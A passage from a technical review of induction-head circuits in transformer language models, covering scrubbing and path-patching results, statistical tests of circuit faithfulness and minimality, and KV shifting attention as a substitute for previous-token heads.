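| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Includes other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Includes heads that find copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
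| Includes exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

The combined result is close to the product of the individual results in every row. This isn't guaranteed, but here it shows how moderate errors in separate links compound into a large error in the circuit. The standard account recovers at least half the loss for each input alone, but only about a third for all of them together.

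The last row is relevant to whether the earlier head has a fixed offset. This tokenizer splits some apostrophes into two tokens, and at the end of "I've" the head skips both and attends to "I". It also tends to attend two tokens back when the previous token is "a", and attends more than usual to the current token when that token is a full stop. The final account distinguishes these positions from ordinary ones when it borrows an attention pattern. This raised recovery for keys from 91% to 94%, so the exceptions help the induction heads slightly.

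The scrubbing analysis's 89% and path patching's 73.5% are not directly comparable. The scrubbing analysis compares average losses on tokens where induction tends to help, so improvements on some tokens can cancel out errors on others. Path patching takes the absolute difference in loss for each token, over ordinary text. In one example, a text mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival, and the original model predicts a second "Folk" after "Newport". A patched model that is worse at induction gets a lower loss on "Jazz", which path patching correctly counts as a discrepancy.

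Both analyses improved when they allowed matches on several tokens. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows how fixed-offset heads can support such matching in sequences where the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens. In the paper's construction, the first layer has $k$ heads, which read from offsets 1 to $k$. A second-layer head compares the last $k$ tokens with every earlier group of $k$ and attends to the tokens that followed similar groups.

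Partial matches also increase the attention weight. With $k = 2$ and a score of 3 for each matching token, the weights for two, one and no matches are in the ratio $e^6 : e^3 : 1$, or about 403 to 20 to 1. Trained transformers developed the predicted attention patterns, so offset-2 heads can form when a task requires them, even though they are uncommon in language models.

### Testing a complete circuit

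Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for whole circuits. They treat a circuit as a set of edges, where an edge is a connection through which one component reads another's output. Running the circuit alone means replacing what travels along all other edges. They propose three idealised tests:

- **Equivalence** asks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins between 40% and 60% of the time.
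- **Independence** removes the circuit and asks whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's. It uses a permutation test with a measure of dependence that can also detect non-linear relationships.
- **Minimality** asks whether every edge matters. It removes each edge in turn and compares the effect with that of removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit, which presumably does nothing useful. An edge is unnecessary if the data reject the hypothesis that its removal has a larger effect than over 90% of such removals.

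Two circuits that the researchers had compiled into models by design passed all three tests. The four circuits found in trained models did less well:

| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% | fails | passes ($p = 0.669$) | passes |
| Indirect object | 24% | fails | fails ($p = 0.01$) | fails |
| Greater-than | 7% | fails | fails ($p < 0.001$) | fails |
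| Docstring | 10% | fails | fails ($p = 0.01$) | passes in the main results |

The indirect-object circuit completes sentences such as "John gave an apple to" with the right name, the greater-than circuit predicts a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts a variable name in code. The paper's main results list the docstring circuit as passing the minimality test, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges were significant and that only the induction and compiled circuits passed.

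We can infer little about how much worse the induction circuit performs from its failure on the equivalence test, because the test counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit that was slightly worse on every input would also fail. With 40 inputs, a circuit could also pass despite winning on only 11.

Its two passes are also weaker evidence than they seem. In all three tests, passing means failing to reject the null hypothesis, so a test with too little data will pass a bad circuit. (The caption of the paper's results table states the reverse definition of passing.) The induction dataset has only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure. The Bonferroni correction for testing many edges makes minimality easier to pass, because it requires stronger evidence to call an edge unnecessary.

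Shi and colleagues also compare each circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit has to beat 96 of them before we can conclude with 95% confidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The induction circuit met this threshold against random circuits with 30% of the model's edges. Removing it also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. These comparisons support the choice of edges, but none of the tests measures what information those edges carry. A circuit could pass even if its earlier head read from offset 2 or joined pieces of words, so the offset has to be tested separately.

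### What later circuit tests found

Comparison with random circuits has become common, but it is an easy test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of equal size, and every circuit beat all 100. Some later studies use stricter controls:

- *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) chose heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, against random heads from the same layers. A group of 189 heads in a Qwen model performed better alone than the intact model did. An equivalence test could reject such a circuit for being too good.
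- *Circuit Condensation* (2026) further trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. The induction score was 1.00 with all edges, 0.00 without the circuit and 0.96 without a random set. The contrast is clear, but it describes models that the researchers had altered.
- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests whether a circuit is specific to its task. Circuits made of whole components were not, because those for different tasks shared many of the same feed-forward blocks.

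Testing one edge at a time can also make a circuit look minimal when it isn't. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that a circuit may break when any single part is removed but still work when several are removed together. If two heads write opposite vectors, for example, removing one changes the output, but removing both does not. *Circuit Condensation* therefore tested every subset of edges in the 19 circuits small enough to allow it, each with at most 13 edges.

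Even a minimal circuit may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) enumerated the candidate explanations for very small networks and found multiple circuits that reproduced the same behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on the indirect-object task, in GPT-2 small and in five models that differed only in random seed. It concludes that behaviour does not determine the circuit. Its clearest evidence comes from 30 simpler networks that all solved their task perfectly, although the smallest sufficient group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

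Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that different wordings of a task tend to activate different circuits. An induction claim therefore requires testing the link between the two heads on several kinds of repeated text, because a single kind may reveal only one of several routes that the model uses.

### Building the shift into the architecture

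If induction needs previous-token heads only for the shift, a model whose architecture supplies the shift should be able to do without them. The KV shifting attention of Xu and colleagues makes it possible to test this. Each head mixes the key at a position with the key one place back, and does the same with values:

$$\hat{k}_i = \alpha_1 k_i + \alpha_2 k_{i-1} \qquad\qquad \hat{v}_i = \beta_1 v_i + \beta_2 v_{i-1}$$

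The model learns the four numbers for each head. With $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, the key at "Lovelace" comes from "Ada" and the value from "Lovelace". A head can then match the second "Ada" with the first and copy "Lovelace", all in one layer.

Xu and colleagues trained small models on random sequences in which a repeated token always has the same successor. A standard one-layer model had difficulty learning the task. A standard two-layer model learned it perfectly, as did a one-layer model with KV shifting, which learned much faster. Adding more standard layers, up to four, didn't speed up learning.

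The shift did not improve learning on a task that required predicting tokens from memorised three-token sequences. Mixing neighbouring tokens might also help on that task, so this result suggests that the shift does not help induction simply by mixing them. Extending the shift to two or three tokens back did not help further in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Both results fit the idea that induction benefits from separating the token a head matches from the one it copies, and that an offset of 1 is enough to do so.

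KV shifting also helped larger models. A 2.9-billion-parameter model with KV shifting averaged 38.6 on a set of benchmarks after training on 500 billion tokens, compared with 36.5 for the standard model. At 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the averages were 38.8 and 38.1. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run each, and better benchmark scores could come from something other than induction.

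The small-model experiment is good evidence that a one-token shift can replace the first layer's contribution to this task. It can't establish that previous-token heads in ordinary language models do nothing else, or that every induction head relies on a previous-token head. Counting strong previous-token heads in matched models with and without KV shifting would help test whether these heads mainly support induction. If they do, the models with KV shifting should develop fewer of them.
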